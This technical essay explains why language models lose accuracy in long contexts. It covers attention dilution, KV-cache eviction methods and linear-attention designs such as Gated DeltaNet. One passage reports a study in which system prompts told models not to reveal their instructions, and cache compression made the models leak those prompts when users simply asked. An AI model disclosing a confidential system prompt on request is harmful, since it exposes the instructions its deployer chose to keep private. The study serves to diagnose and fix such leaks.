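In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used a relevant passage well when it was at the beginning or end of the context, and less well when it was near the middle. The title of their paper, *Lost in the Middle*, became the usual name for the effect.

By mid-2025, position had largely stopped affecting how well models did the simplest task, finding a hidden sentence. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, with the sentence at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths, and found no notable difference between positions.

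Position still mattered in a copying task. Chroma gave models a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single odd word somewhere in it (for instance, "apples" among copies of "apple"), and asked them to reproduce it exactly. They put the odd word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning, and this advantage grew with the length of the text. The two results are compatible because a query can match the content of a hidden sentence about writing advice, but to place "apples" correctly, a model has to track how many identical words came before it, which gets harder further into the text.

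### More text, with nothing to search for

A model might find every relevant passage and still do worse because the text is long. To separate the effect of length from failures to find the relevant passages, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems that models usually solve and put padding between the information and the question in each. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short Python functions) and a task of their own, in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

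Du and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, small open models with full attention. (Version 0.3 dropped the sliding window of the original Mistral 7B.) In a separate run, they had each model recite the information and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. When they padded MMLU problems to 30,000 tokens with Paul Graham's essays, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2 percentage points.

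The gap was even wider on the addition task. With about 7,000 tokens of context, Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 37%, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points. Mistral's accuracy fell from 68% to 24%, and its recitation score fell by 2 points.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. At 30,000 spaces, both models' scores still fell by at least 7 points on every task. In one failed example, the problem sets x1 to 100 and x2 to x1, then asks for x3, which is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model's answer correctly says that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it says x2 is unknown and concludes that the problem can't be solved.

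In the most demanding version, they masked the padding completely. Attention could then reach only the tokens of the original short problem, although the question still stood thousands of positions after the information. Accuracy, calculated from the drops that Du and colleagues report, was as follows:

| Model and task | No padding | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
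| Llama, adding variables | 97.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 86.1% | 82.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama, MMLU | 62.8% | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | 35.3% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, adding variables | 66.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 64.5% | 59.7% | 49.4% |
| Mistral, MMLU | 53.8% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% |

The masked tokens received no attention, so distraction can't explain these losses, which leaves distance as the remaining explanation. Both models use rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score for a pair of tokens changes with the distance between them. Du and colleagues connect the drop to an explanation from earlier work, that positions are unevenly represented in training. On that account, a model is trained on far more pairs of nearby tokens than pairs 30,000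 positions apart, and handles the larger distances badly.

Distance isn't the whole explanation. When Du and colleagues moved the information next to the question and put 30,000 spaces visible to the model in front of both, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. This arrangement doesn't change the distances within the problem, but the spaces can draw attention away from it.

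The title's "length alone" therefore covers at least two effects. The masked version removes the extra tokens but keeps the distance, while the version with the spaces in front does the opposite. The experiment has no version that removes both, and with rotary encoding such a version would be pointless. If the whole problem sat together at the end and the model couldn't see anything before it, the distances and the scores would match those in the short prompt, apart from rounding errors.

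Larger models did much better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors adding the variables with up to 30,000 spaces. GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.8% to 80.8%, but Gemini's rose by 6 to 9 points. Du and colleagues didn't measure recitation in the closed models, which sometimes refused to repeat a long input, so the finding that accuracy falls despite near-perfect retrieval comes from two small models. All five models tested are well behind those of 2026. The experiment shows that this kind of failure exists but gives little indication of how common it still is.

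Du and colleagues also tried a simple fix in which the model first recites the relevant information, then answers in a fresh context that holds only the recited text and the question. On GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, compared with 76.2% for the same procedure without padding. GPT-4o gained less, going from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens on the harder of two RULER question-answering tasks and staying at 88.2% at 128,000 tokens on the easier one. The method depends on accurate recitation, because anything the model fails to recite is missing from the second context.

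### Text that resembles the answer

Real documents are harder to search than blank space because they contain passages that almost answer the question. Chroma tested the effect of adding up to four such passages, called distractors, while keeping the question and the hidden sentence the same at every text length. In one case, the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence gave the answer, which was to write every week. The distractors included the best advice from a college professor and the worst advice from the same classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and these differences were larger in longer texts.

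Chroma also wrote eight hidden sentences for each question, some close to it in wording and meaning and others only loosely related. In short texts, the better models found even the loosely related sentences. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for those than for the close matches. The questions and hidden sentences stayed the same, so the added text caused the decline. This supports NoLiMa's finding with a test that doesn't depend on knowledge about museums.

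All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which destroyed its argument but kept its topic. This was unexpected, because an out-of-place sentence ought to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma offers no explanation, but the result is a reason not to assume that models search a text the way a person does.

To get closer to practical use, Chroma took 306 questions about long chat histories from LongMemEval, a test of conversational memory. Each model answered them once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better with the short version. Letting models reason before they answered improved results with both versions but didn't close the gap.

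Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the dates, although it did. Chroma counts this as a failure, the same as a confident wrong answer, which GPT models gave more often when there were distractors. A user would probably prefer the refusal, so accuracy alone makes Claude look worse than it was in practice.

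Chroma's product finds relevant passages for models, so the company has a commercial interest in concluding that models do better with a few well-chosen passages than with everything at once. But it published its code, and its chat test compares the two directly, so anyone can repeat the comparison on a newer model. Chroma's results date from July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores show how much one of these abilities can improve in little more than a year.

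### How the right token loses its weight

Some loss with length follows from the softmax. Suppose one token holds the answer and its score is 10 higher than that of every other token. Its weight among n tokens is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+(n-1)}$$

If the right token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, it gets e¹⁰, or about 22,026, times the weight of each. That is 96% of the total weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million, because the small weights of the other 999,999 tokens add up. This dilution changes the head's output. If the right token has a value of 10 in some position and the others have 1, the output there falls from 9.6 to 1.2.

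To keep half of the attention weight in a text of n tokens, the right token's score needs a lead of about ln n, which is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million. The required lead grows slowly but without limit, by 0.7 each time the text doubles in length. Leads this large require large scores, which make attention hard to approximate quickly under Alman and Song's theorem.

Unlike unrelated text, distractors can take much of the weight even in a short context. Suppose the seven wrong poems among the eight about rain each score only 2 below the right one. The right poem then gets just 51% of the weight, even with no other text present. Adding a million unrelated tokens lowers that share further.

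### Remedies for dilution

The most direct remedy is a sharper softmax, which multiplies all scores by a constant before taking exponentials. Doubling the scores turns a lead of 10 into 20, which gives the right token 99.8% of the weight among a million tokens. But a sharper softmax also makes it harder for a head to average over many tokens, as it might have to when counting words. Yang and Li's controlled experiment on cutting low-scoring tokens showed a similar trade-off, but their test of a trained model did not. A length-scaled softmax limits the harm to averaging by raising the multiplier only as the text grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its length. If the multiplier is 1 at 1,000 tokens, it is 2 at a million.

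A mild form of length scaling is already in use. Chroma extended the Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, a 2023 method that adjusts the position encoding and also multiplies the attention scores. For a fourfold extension, YaRN's standard formula gives a multiplier of about 1.3. A token whose score leads the others by 10 gets 40% of the weight at the original length. At four times that length, it would get 14% without the multiplier and about 77% with it. The multiplier more than offsets the added length in this example, yet the Qwen models' performance still declined as the input grew. Chroma didn't run the models without YaRN, so its results don't show how much the scaling helped, only that it didn't fully prevent the decline.

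Layers can also work together to find an answer held by one token among a million. A lower layer can copy that token's content into nearby tokens, which gives a higher layer more places to find it. If 100 tokens then carry the answer, each with an attention score 10 above the other tokens', they together get 69% of the attention weight, compared with 2% for one token alone. Parallel heads also help if their errors differ. Adding the outputs of 64 heads that pick up the same faint signal with independent noise makes the signal eight times stronger relative to the noise.

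Layers do work together in trained models. In induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, one layer records at each token which token came before it. A later layer uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what followed it. This produces a more specific match than the token's own meaning would, and so a bigger lead over other tokens. This doesn't show that a model will learn to do the same over a million tokens.

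To resist dilution, a model probably has to train on long texts, where it can learn to score relevant tokens far enough above the rest, even across large distances. MiniMax lengthened M2's training texts in stages from 8,000 to 32,000 and then 192,000 tokens, using joined-up code files, long PDFs and groups of related documents. The test score of 99 for finding several hidden facts at 128,000 tokens is consistent with this working, but MiniMax reports no comparison with a model trained only on shorter texts. The test is also a modest one, because going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens raises the lead that relevant tokens need by only 1.4.

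Deleting useless tokens would also help, since a deleted token gets no attention weight, and models sometimes do perform better with eviction than with the full cache. Du and colleagues' masked problems suggest that this benefit is limited. If a program deletes the padding but the remaining tokens keep their old position numbers, the question is still 30,000 positions away from the information it depends on.

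## Deleting stored tokens, from simple rules to learned deletion

Deleting entries is the most direct way to shrink the KV cache. The program sets a budget, such as 1,024 tokens for each key-value head, and permanently removes entries whenever a head exceeds it. Most methods select tokens separately for each head, so a token deleted from one head can remain in another. Until 2024, the leading methods used fixed rules based on position or past attention. Those rules now serve mainly as baselines for trained methods, several of which have scored higher than the full cache on some tests.

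### Attention sinks

The simplest rule keeps only the most recent tokens. Mistral 7B was built to work this way, but a model trained with full attention can break down if it is restricted to recent tokens afterwards. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, measured this effect using perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held the last 1,024 tokens. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the last 1,020 instead reduced the perplexity to 5.40.

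The meaning of the first four tokens hardly matters. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. They attribute this to the softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. During training, the surplus weight settles on the first tokens, because every later query can attend to them. Xiao and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks. If a sink holds 90% of the weight, deleting it makes the weight of every other token ten times as large, and the head's output changes greatly.

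Models differ in how much they depend on their sinks. Llama-2-7B's perplexity fell from 3,360 with no first tokens kept to 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four, while Falcon-7B's only fell from 17.90 to 12.12. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model with the same extra token at the start of every text, and for that model, keeping this one token was enough.

StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a window of the most recent tokens. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache, not in the original text, so the distance between a query and a key never exceeds the size of the cache. Several models ran stably this way over 4 million tokens. They could not recall anything that had left the window, so StreamingLLM keeps a long chat fluent but doesn't extend the model's memory.

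### Rules based on past attention

*H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds up the attention each token has received from all queries so far and deletes the token with the lowest total when the cache is full. It reserves part of the cache for recent tokens, which have had little time to collect attention. Zhang and colleagues found that a few tokens, which they called "heavy hitters", have very large totals, and that masking them sharply reduced accuracy. With 20% of the full cache, the method roughly preserved the accuracy of OPT-30B, a 2022 Meta model, on six tasks.

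*SnapKV* (2024) scores the tokens once, at the end of prefill, using only the last w queries of the prompt. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *IndexMem*, write the score of token t in a prompt of L tokens as

$$S_t=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=L-w}^{L-1} a_{i,t}$$

where a_{i,t} is the attention weight that query i gives to token t. If the prompt ends with a question, these queries come from the question itself, which gives SnapKV a large advantage over a rule that must choose without it.

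The prompt "Memo: train leaves nine sharp. When?" shows how the rules differ. Each word counts as one token here, and the table gives invented attention weights for one head, with each row adding up to one.

| Query | Memo | train | leaves | nine | sharp | when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 1.00 | | | | | |
| train | 0.70 | 0.30 | | | | |
| leaves | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | | | |
| nine | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
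| sharp | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| when | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | 3.30 | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Suppose the head may keep three tokens after reading the prompt.

- StreamingLLM, with one sink and a window of two, keeps "Memo", "sharp" and "when".
- H2O, with one place for the latest token and two for the highest totals, keeps "Memo", "train" and "when".
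- SnapKV, with a window of one query, keeps "when" and the two earlier tokens in its row with the largest weights, "Memo" and "nine".

Only SnapKV has kept the answer. But if the user then asks what leaves at nine, only H2O still has "train". Neither method could keep both answers, because three places can't hold the sink, the latest token and two answers. In a real model the loss may be milder, because the entry for "sharp" in a higher layer can carry some information copied from "nine". H2O's attention totals also favour early tokens, since "Memo" could receive attention from six queries and "sharp" from only two.

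*KVzip* (2025) prompts the model to repeat the whole context and scores each cache entry by the highest attention weight it receives during the repetition. This takes another pass over the text, but the scores don't depend on a particular question, so the reduced cache can be used for many different questions.

### A retention score that decays

Past attention is a poor predictor of whether a token will be needed later if it hasn't been needed yet. *Cache What Lasts* (Bui, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes TRIM-KV, which scores each token from its content when the model first processes it. A small network in each layer, called a gate, takes the token's vector and produces a number β between 0 and 1 for each key-value head. The token's retention score is βᵃ, where *a* is the number of tokens processed since then. When a head exceeds its budget, the program deletes the token with the lowest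 current score.

With β = 0.99, the score halves every 69 tokens, and with β = 0.999, every 693. A token with β = 0.999 still scores 0.74 after 300 positions, while one with β = 0.99 scores 0.37 after only 100, so the newer token is deleted first.

Deletion is all or nothing, which makes it hard to train a gate by small adjustments. During training the program therefore deletes nothing, and scales down each attention weight according to the token's retention score. The model's own weights stay fixed. The gates learn to keep its output probabilities close to those of the original model and to predict the actual next token. They also incur a penalty when the retention scores in a head add up to more than the budget M:

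$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta_i^{\,t-i}-M\right)$$

Bui and colleagues trained gates for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on worked mathematics problems. With the full cache, the model solved 65.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, a high-school competition, averaged over 64 attempts. With the cache limited to 4,096 tokens per head, it solved 75.8%. With gates trained without the penalty, it solved only 42.9%. The gates only select tokens for deletion at test time, so the higher score can't come from new mathematical skills in the model's weights.

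This case favours deletion because the problems are short and the cache fills up with the model's own working, much of which is useless once a step is finished. Results are worse on long inputs. On LongMemEval, the test of conversational memory that Chroma also used, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 49.4% with the full cache, 44.8% with 32,768 tokens per head and 34.0% with 8,192. SnapKV did much worse, scoring 27.8% with 32,768 tokens per head.

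One task in another test gives the model a long list of random keys and values and asks for the value of one key. With 4,096 tokens kept per head, the score fell from 66% to 0. No gate could have done well, because nothing in the list shows which pair the question will be about. The list is similar to the random bits in Haris and Onak's proof, and a program has to keep all of it, though it can use cheaper memory outside the GPU. On a task that links several facts, TRIM-KV scored 49.2, compared with 49.6 for the full cache, while H2O, SnapKV and StreamingLLM all scored below 1.

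Bui and colleagues also report that a small Microsoft model scored 34.1% on LongBench v2, against 28.8% with the full cache. Each question has four choices, so guessing gives 25%, and scores this close to guessing are a weak basis for comparison.

The gates learned some of the older rules without being programmed to. Sliding windows appeared mostly in early layers and attention sinks in later ones. Some heads kept numbers and operators, and others kept full stops, possibly because a full stop can hold a summary of the sentence before it.

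### One budget for the whole model

TRIM-KV gives every head the same budget, although heads differ in how long they use a token. *Make Each Token Count* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 98 long dialogues with text and images. In one head, only 13.8% of tokens were still among the 256 most attended for some query at least 4,096 positions later. Most heads soon stopped using old tokens, but a few continued to use them. Deletion looked less promising on the six novels, where successive queries together came to use much of the cache.

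Bui and colleagues rank the tokens of all layers and heads together. For a model with 36 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, a budget of 256 tokens per head becomes a shared budget of 73,728 tokens, so one head can keep thousands while another keeps almost none. This works only if a score of 0.9 means the same in every head. Each head has its own first stage of the gate, but all heads therefore share the weights that compute the final score.

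The table shows how the method performed on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images and video. Scores are averaged over seven benchmarks and given as a percentage of the score with the full cache.

| Average budget per head | SnapKV | TRIM-KV | One shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 58% | 97% | 103% |
| 512 tokens | 53% | 93% | 104% |
| 256 tokens | 44% | 85% | 101% |
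| 128 tokens | 36% | 68% | 98% |
| 64 tokens | not reported | 52% | 81% |

TRIM-KV is a more informative baseline here than SnapKV, which was designed for a single deletion before a short answer and is weak on these long reasoning tasks. On visual mathematics problems, with 256 tokens kept per head, the new method with its shared budget scored 51.6% and TRIM-KV scored 40.8%, compared with 48.7% for the full cache. Without the shared scoring weights, the new method fell to 40.1%, so the common scale they provide accounts for its whole gain over TRIM-KV on these problems.

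In a test on long dialogues about images, the model's answers received an average grade of 4.09 when it kept 512 tokens per head, compared with 3.57 when it kept the full cache. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the answers. The gates were trained on a set made for the same benchmark, which did not include the test dialogues.

Bui and colleagues attribute these gains to reduced dilution of attention. They prove that dilution falls whenever deletion removes a larger share of the irrelevant tokens' weight than of the useful tokens' weight, but note that less dilution doesn't guarantee better answers. The table also lists the gains of 1 to 4% without error margins. There is much stronger evidence that a small fraction of the cache can match the full cache on these tasks than that it does better.

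### Learning from recorded text

Apple's KV Policy trains a separate scorer for each key-value head by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and makes the more successful ones more likely. Moschella, Manduchi and Sener (*Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache*, 2026) first run the language model over a collection of texts and store its queries, keys and values. The training program then cuts a recorded text at a random point, and the scorer ranks the tokens before the cut using only their keys, values and positions. The recording shows how much attention each of those tokens received from the tokens after the cut.

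A good ranking loses little of this future attention at any cache size. Suppose three tokens will receive 6, 3 and 1 units. Ranking them in that order loses 10 units if the cache holds no tokens, 4 if it holds one and 1 if it holds two, for a total loss of 15. Swapping the first two raises the total to 10 + 7 + 1 = 18. The reward is minus the total loss divided by the lowest possible total, so the best ranking gets −1 and the other gets −1.2. The program samples several rankings of the same tokens, compares each ranking's reward with the average of the others, and adjusts the scorer towards the better rankings. The language model doesn't need to run again during this training.

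Moschella and colleagues tried training the scorer to predict future attention directly, but a few attention sinks dominated the training, so the scorer learned little about how the other tokens ranked in importance. When they trained it to predict ranks instead, it made mistakes among the most important tokens, which did the most harm at small memory budgets.

The scorers for Qwen2.5-7B were trained on texts of about 4,500 tokens. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, KV Policy beat every fixed rule tested at every budget, even though SnapKV and a similar rule could use attention from the question and KV Policy could not. The scorers also worked on tasks outside their training data, though those trained on conversations did better at summarising government reports and those trained on RULER did better at finding passages.

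The reward is still an indirect measure of good answers. Future attention doesn't account for the value vectors, and Wan and colleagues' two-token example shows how misleading that can be. The recordings also come from a model with its full cache. After a deletion, the model may write something different and then need tokens that weren't needed in the recording.

*On the Limits of Learned Importance Scoring for KV Cache Compression* (Steele, 2026) describes a scorer with 1.7 million weights, trained to predict attention up to 64 tokens ahead. When the scorer chose which tenth of the cache to keep, perplexity was 12.31, compared with 12.45 for random deletion, 11.98 for keeping the first four and most recent tokens, and 8.42 for the full cache. Removing parts of the scorer did not worsen the results, and a version that used only position did slightly better than the full scorer. Steele suggests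 that circularity may explain the failure, since the right score depends on later queries, which depend on the text the model writes, which depends on what the program has deleted.

Steele's negative result is narrow. It comes from one 1.1-billion-weight model and texts of at most 2,048 tokens, and the scorer was trained to predict amounts of attention, an approach that Moschella and colleagues also found inadequate. The good result for random deletion is also odd, because keeping a random tenth of the cache will usually delete the first tokens, and deleting those raised perplexity into the thousands for Llama 2, though not for Falcon. The larger tests of TRIM-KV and KV Policy show that learning can help, but they don't show that it removes the circularity. *KVpop* reduces this problem by scoring a token only at the moment of deletion, when the program has seen more of the text that follows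 it.

### Lost boundaries and lost instructions

A prompt for a chat model usually opens with instructions and closes with the user's question and a marker for the start of the answer. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (Garcia, 2026) reports that losing these parts can harm answers so much that no choice of deletion rule makes up for it. Garcia implemented simplified versions of seven rules, including StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV and random deletion, in one program that cut prompts from about 1,920 tokens to 256. On 162 questions about documents, Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.315 without deletion, where 1 means that all words match the reference answer. With each of the seven rules, it scored at most 0.038 and often repeated the same phrases until it reached the length limit.

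Garcia then reserved 10% of the budget for each end of the prompt, 52 tokens in all. The score for deleting the least recently used token, the simplest rule, rose from 0.011 to 0.282. Random deletion rose from 0.027 to 0.250, and H2O from 0.038 to 0.290. With both ends protected, most rules differed little. On Mistral-7B, the rules based on attention beat the simplest one by 0.011 to 0.021. Versions of two other rules that select tokens separately for each head, as their inventors intended, gained another 0.03 to 0.04.

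StreamingLLM's score of only 0.027 in this test is puzzling, because it keeps the first four tokens and about 250 recent ones, which should include the question throughout a 128-token answer. Perhaps the model needs more than four tokens of the opening instructions, or the simplified version behaves differently from the original. Protecting the ends of the text also helps much less in long texts. When Qwen3-4B had to find a hidden sentence in 64,000 tokens with a budget of 4,096, protection raised the simplest rule's result from 34.7% to 39.8% of the full-cache score. Protecting the ends takes few enough resources to be worth doing anyway, but it doesn't help find the right tokens in the middle.

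Deletion can also remove one instruction but keep another. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five deletion rules on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Each prompt began with an instruction not to reveal its instructions, followed by one on how to answer, for example in a certain language or format. The rules deleted entries only from this system prompt.

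As more stored tokens were deleted, the models still followed the second instruction well, but they began to reveal the prompt when a user simply asked for it. At very high deletion rates the leaks declined, because too little of the prompt was left to reveal. A company that checked only the format of answers would have missed the leaks.

Most of the rules had deleted far more of the first instruction than of the second. This is expected of StreamingLLM, which favours recent tokens, and of SnapKV, whose last queries belong to the second instruction. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order, the instruction about how to answer suffered instead. A rule based on the length of the key vectors deleted almost equally from both instructions, but that wasn't enough, because it often chose the wrong tokens within each.

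Chen and colleagues tried two fixes at the same deletion rate. One exempts chosen keywords from deletion, and the other makes an existing rule delete about the same share of each instruction. Both reduced the leaks with little loss elsewhere. But someone has to mark the keywords or the boundaries between instructions. That is easy for a system prompt a company wrote itself but hard for an arbitrary document.

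### Why deleted tokens may free no memory

A method that deletes 90% of the tokens in a laboratory test can save much less in a working system. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one reason in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, a post on Nvidia's research site. Rules such as H2O need attention scores that FlashAttention never writes to main memory, so the original H2O code computes and stores the full table and loses FlashAttention's speed. The problem is smaller for SnapKV, because a program can recompute the scores for a few queries at the end of the prompt. TRIM-KV and KV Policy don't need attention scores once they are trained.

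The second reason is the way servers manage memory. Widely used software such as vLLM divides the cache into blocks of about 16 tokens and can reuse a block only when it is completely empty. Mao and colleagues give the example of 16,000 tokens stored in 1,000 blocks. Deleting 14,400 tokens leaves an average of 1.6 per block, so they conclude that almost no memory becomes free.

That is slightly too pessimistic if the surviving tokens are scattered at random. All 16 tokens in a block are then deleted with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so the server frees about 19% of the memory instead of 90%. But if eight heads share each block and each deletes its own random 90%, the probability falls to 0.9¹²⁸, or about one in 700,000.

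The solution is to move the surviving tokens together. A program that deletes only once, after prefill, can copy them into new blocks then, but one that deletes throughout a long answer has to move them repeatedly. TriAttention, a method by Mao and colleagues, moves them about every 128 tokens, either by shifting all later tokens forward or by putting the newest ones into the gaps. Filling the gaps requires far less copying, but the program must then keep track of each token's original position.

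When TriAttention kept 3,072 tokens in the cache, Qwen3-8B matched the full cache's 40.8% accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems. It generated text 2.5 times as fast and used less than a tenth of the cache memory. With 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell to 32.9%. *Make Each Token Count* gives every head its own list of blocks, so heads can keep different numbers of tokens. With a batch of 16 prompts of 16,384 tokens each, this method was slightly slower than TRIM-KV but faster than the full cache for long outputs.

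Deletion can also conflict with sharing the cache between prompts that begin with the same document. If SnapKV deletes entries according to the first user's question, the remaining cache may be useless for the second user's question. The server has to keep the full cache as well, or use a method such as KVzip that doesn't depend on the question.

### Keeping a trace of deleted tokens

Repacking frees memory but does not restore the deleted text. IndexMem, by Yang and colleagues, is designed to reduce that loss. Like the other learned methods, it uses a small trained network to select the tokens to keep. Before deleting the rest, it adds their keys and values to a fixed-size matrix in each layer. Later queries read from this matrix, and a gate controls how much of the result is added to the ordinary attention output.

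With heavy deletion, IndexMem scored up to 25 points higher on RULER than earlier eviction methods. But as with any fixed-size state, a query retrieves only an approximation of the deleted tokens' combined contribution.

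## Folding the past into a fixed-size state: Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Linear and Titans

Linear attention adds every token to a fixed-size matrix, like the one IndexMem uses for deleted tokens, and keeps no cache, so a layer uses the same amount of memory after a million tokens as after a hundred. In several of the largest open models of 2026, about three quarters of the layers work this way. The other layers still store individual tokens, because a fixed-size matrix can't return each of them exactly.

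### A running sum instead of a list

In full attention, the weight of an earlier value depends on the exponential of a dot product, e^(k·q). Linear attention uses the dot product itself as the weight. The output for token t is then

$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^{T}q_t)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^{T}\Big)\,q_t$$

Moving the brackets doesn't change the result, but the sum in the second form no longer involves the query. The program can add each token to the sum once and then discard it:

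$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{T},\qquad o_t=S_t\,q_t$$

The product v kᵀ is a table of every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the state S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens combined. The polynomial methods in Alman and Song's theorem rely on the same regrouping, and linear attention corresponds to keeping only the first power of the polynomial. Early versions of linear attention also passed queries and keys through a function that kept the weights positive, and divided by the sum of the weights. Newer versions usually skip this and rescale the output instead.

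A plain sum has no way to correct itself. Take a head with two-number keys and values that reads a timetable. The key for the train is (1, 0) and the key for the bus is (0, 1), and each value gives an hour and a platform. After "the train leaves at 9 from platform 2" and "the bus leaves at 10 from platform 5", the state is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}9&10\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The query (1, 0) picks out the first column, which is the train's value. If the train's time later changes to 8 o'clock in the text, the model adds (8, 2) to that column. The same query then returns (17, 4), or a train at 17 o'clock from platform 4.

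### The gated delta rule

Gated DeltaNet, which *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced, uses a rule that can overwrite:

$$S_t=a_t\,S_{t-1}\,(I-b_t\,k_t k_t^{T})+b_t\,v_t k_t^{T}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and the gates a and b are numbers between 0 and 1 that small trained layers compute from the current token. The program scales each key to length 1, so multiplying S by (I − b k kᵀ) erases a fraction b of what the state would return for the current key. The last term writes the new value for that key, also scaled by b. The factor a shrinks the old state for all keys.

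The table shows the results of querying for the train and for the bus. Its last four rows show alternative ways to process the new departure time.

| Update | a | b | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the train | 1 | 1 | (9, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Add the bus | 1 | 1 | (9, 2) | (10, 5) |
| Move the train to 8, plain sum | – | – | (17, 4) | (10, 5) |
| Move the train to 8, full overwrite | 1 | 1 | (8, 2) | (10, 5) |
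| Move the train to 8, half strength | 1 | 0.5 | (8.5, 2) | (10, 5) |
| Move the train to 8, with decay | 0.9 | 1 | (8, 2) | (9, 4.5) |

Two earlier designs each had half of this rule. DeltaNet overwrites but has no decay, so old associations stay until something with a similar key replaces them. Mamba-2 lets all its old associations decay but doesn't overwrite specific ones. It is a state space model, a type derived from equations for systems that change over time, but in Tan and colleagues' notation its core update is the running sum with a decay factor. According to *Gated Delta Networks*, the combined rule learns associations better than Mamba-2 and clears its memory more flexibly than DeltaNet.

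The rule can also be read as a way of training the state, and *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this reading to compare designs. The state is treated as a very small model that learns to output v when given k, while the large model reads. Its error is ½|Sk − v|². One step of gradient descent on this error, with b as the learning rate, gives exactly the erasing and writing above. The factor a acts as weight decay, a standard way of shrinking a model's weights during training.

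Applying the rule one token at a time would leave a GPU mostly idle during prefill. Implementations therefore split the text into chunks, compute the combined effect of each chunk's updates with large matrix multiplications, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next.

As with TRIM-KV's retention scores, the model computes the gates for each token before it has seen any later question. TRIM-KV keeps the surviving tokens intact, but a fixed-size state stores all tokens in the same numbers, and a program can't undo a write.

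### Two limits from counting

A state of S bits can't reproduce more than S bits of arbitrary text. It has at most 2^S possible values, so if there are more possible texts than that, at least two of them produce the same state. The model then writes the same thing for both, so it reproduces at least one of them incorrectly. A head whose state consists of 16,384 16-bit numbers has 262,144 bits. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, so the head can hold at most about 15,400 random tokens.

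This limit is loose for a big model. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 69 layers with a fixed-size state and 96 heads, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Each head keeps a 128 × 128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If all 69 layers have 96 such heads, their states together hold about 109 million numbers. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 217 MB, enough for about 100 million random tokens.

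The way a head reads its state sets a much tighter limit. With d-number keys, a matrix can hold at most d independent associations exactly. Once it has stored d keys that point in independent directions, any further key is a mixture of them, and multiplying it by the matrix gives the same mixture of their values, so the head can't give the new key its own value without changing the others. In the timetable, a tram with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6 × (8, 2) + 0.8 × (10, 5) = (12.8, 5.2) before the text has mentioned any tram. Writing the tram's real value, (7, 1), at full strength corrects that answer but changes the train's value to (4.5, −0.5) and the bus's to (5.4, 1.6).

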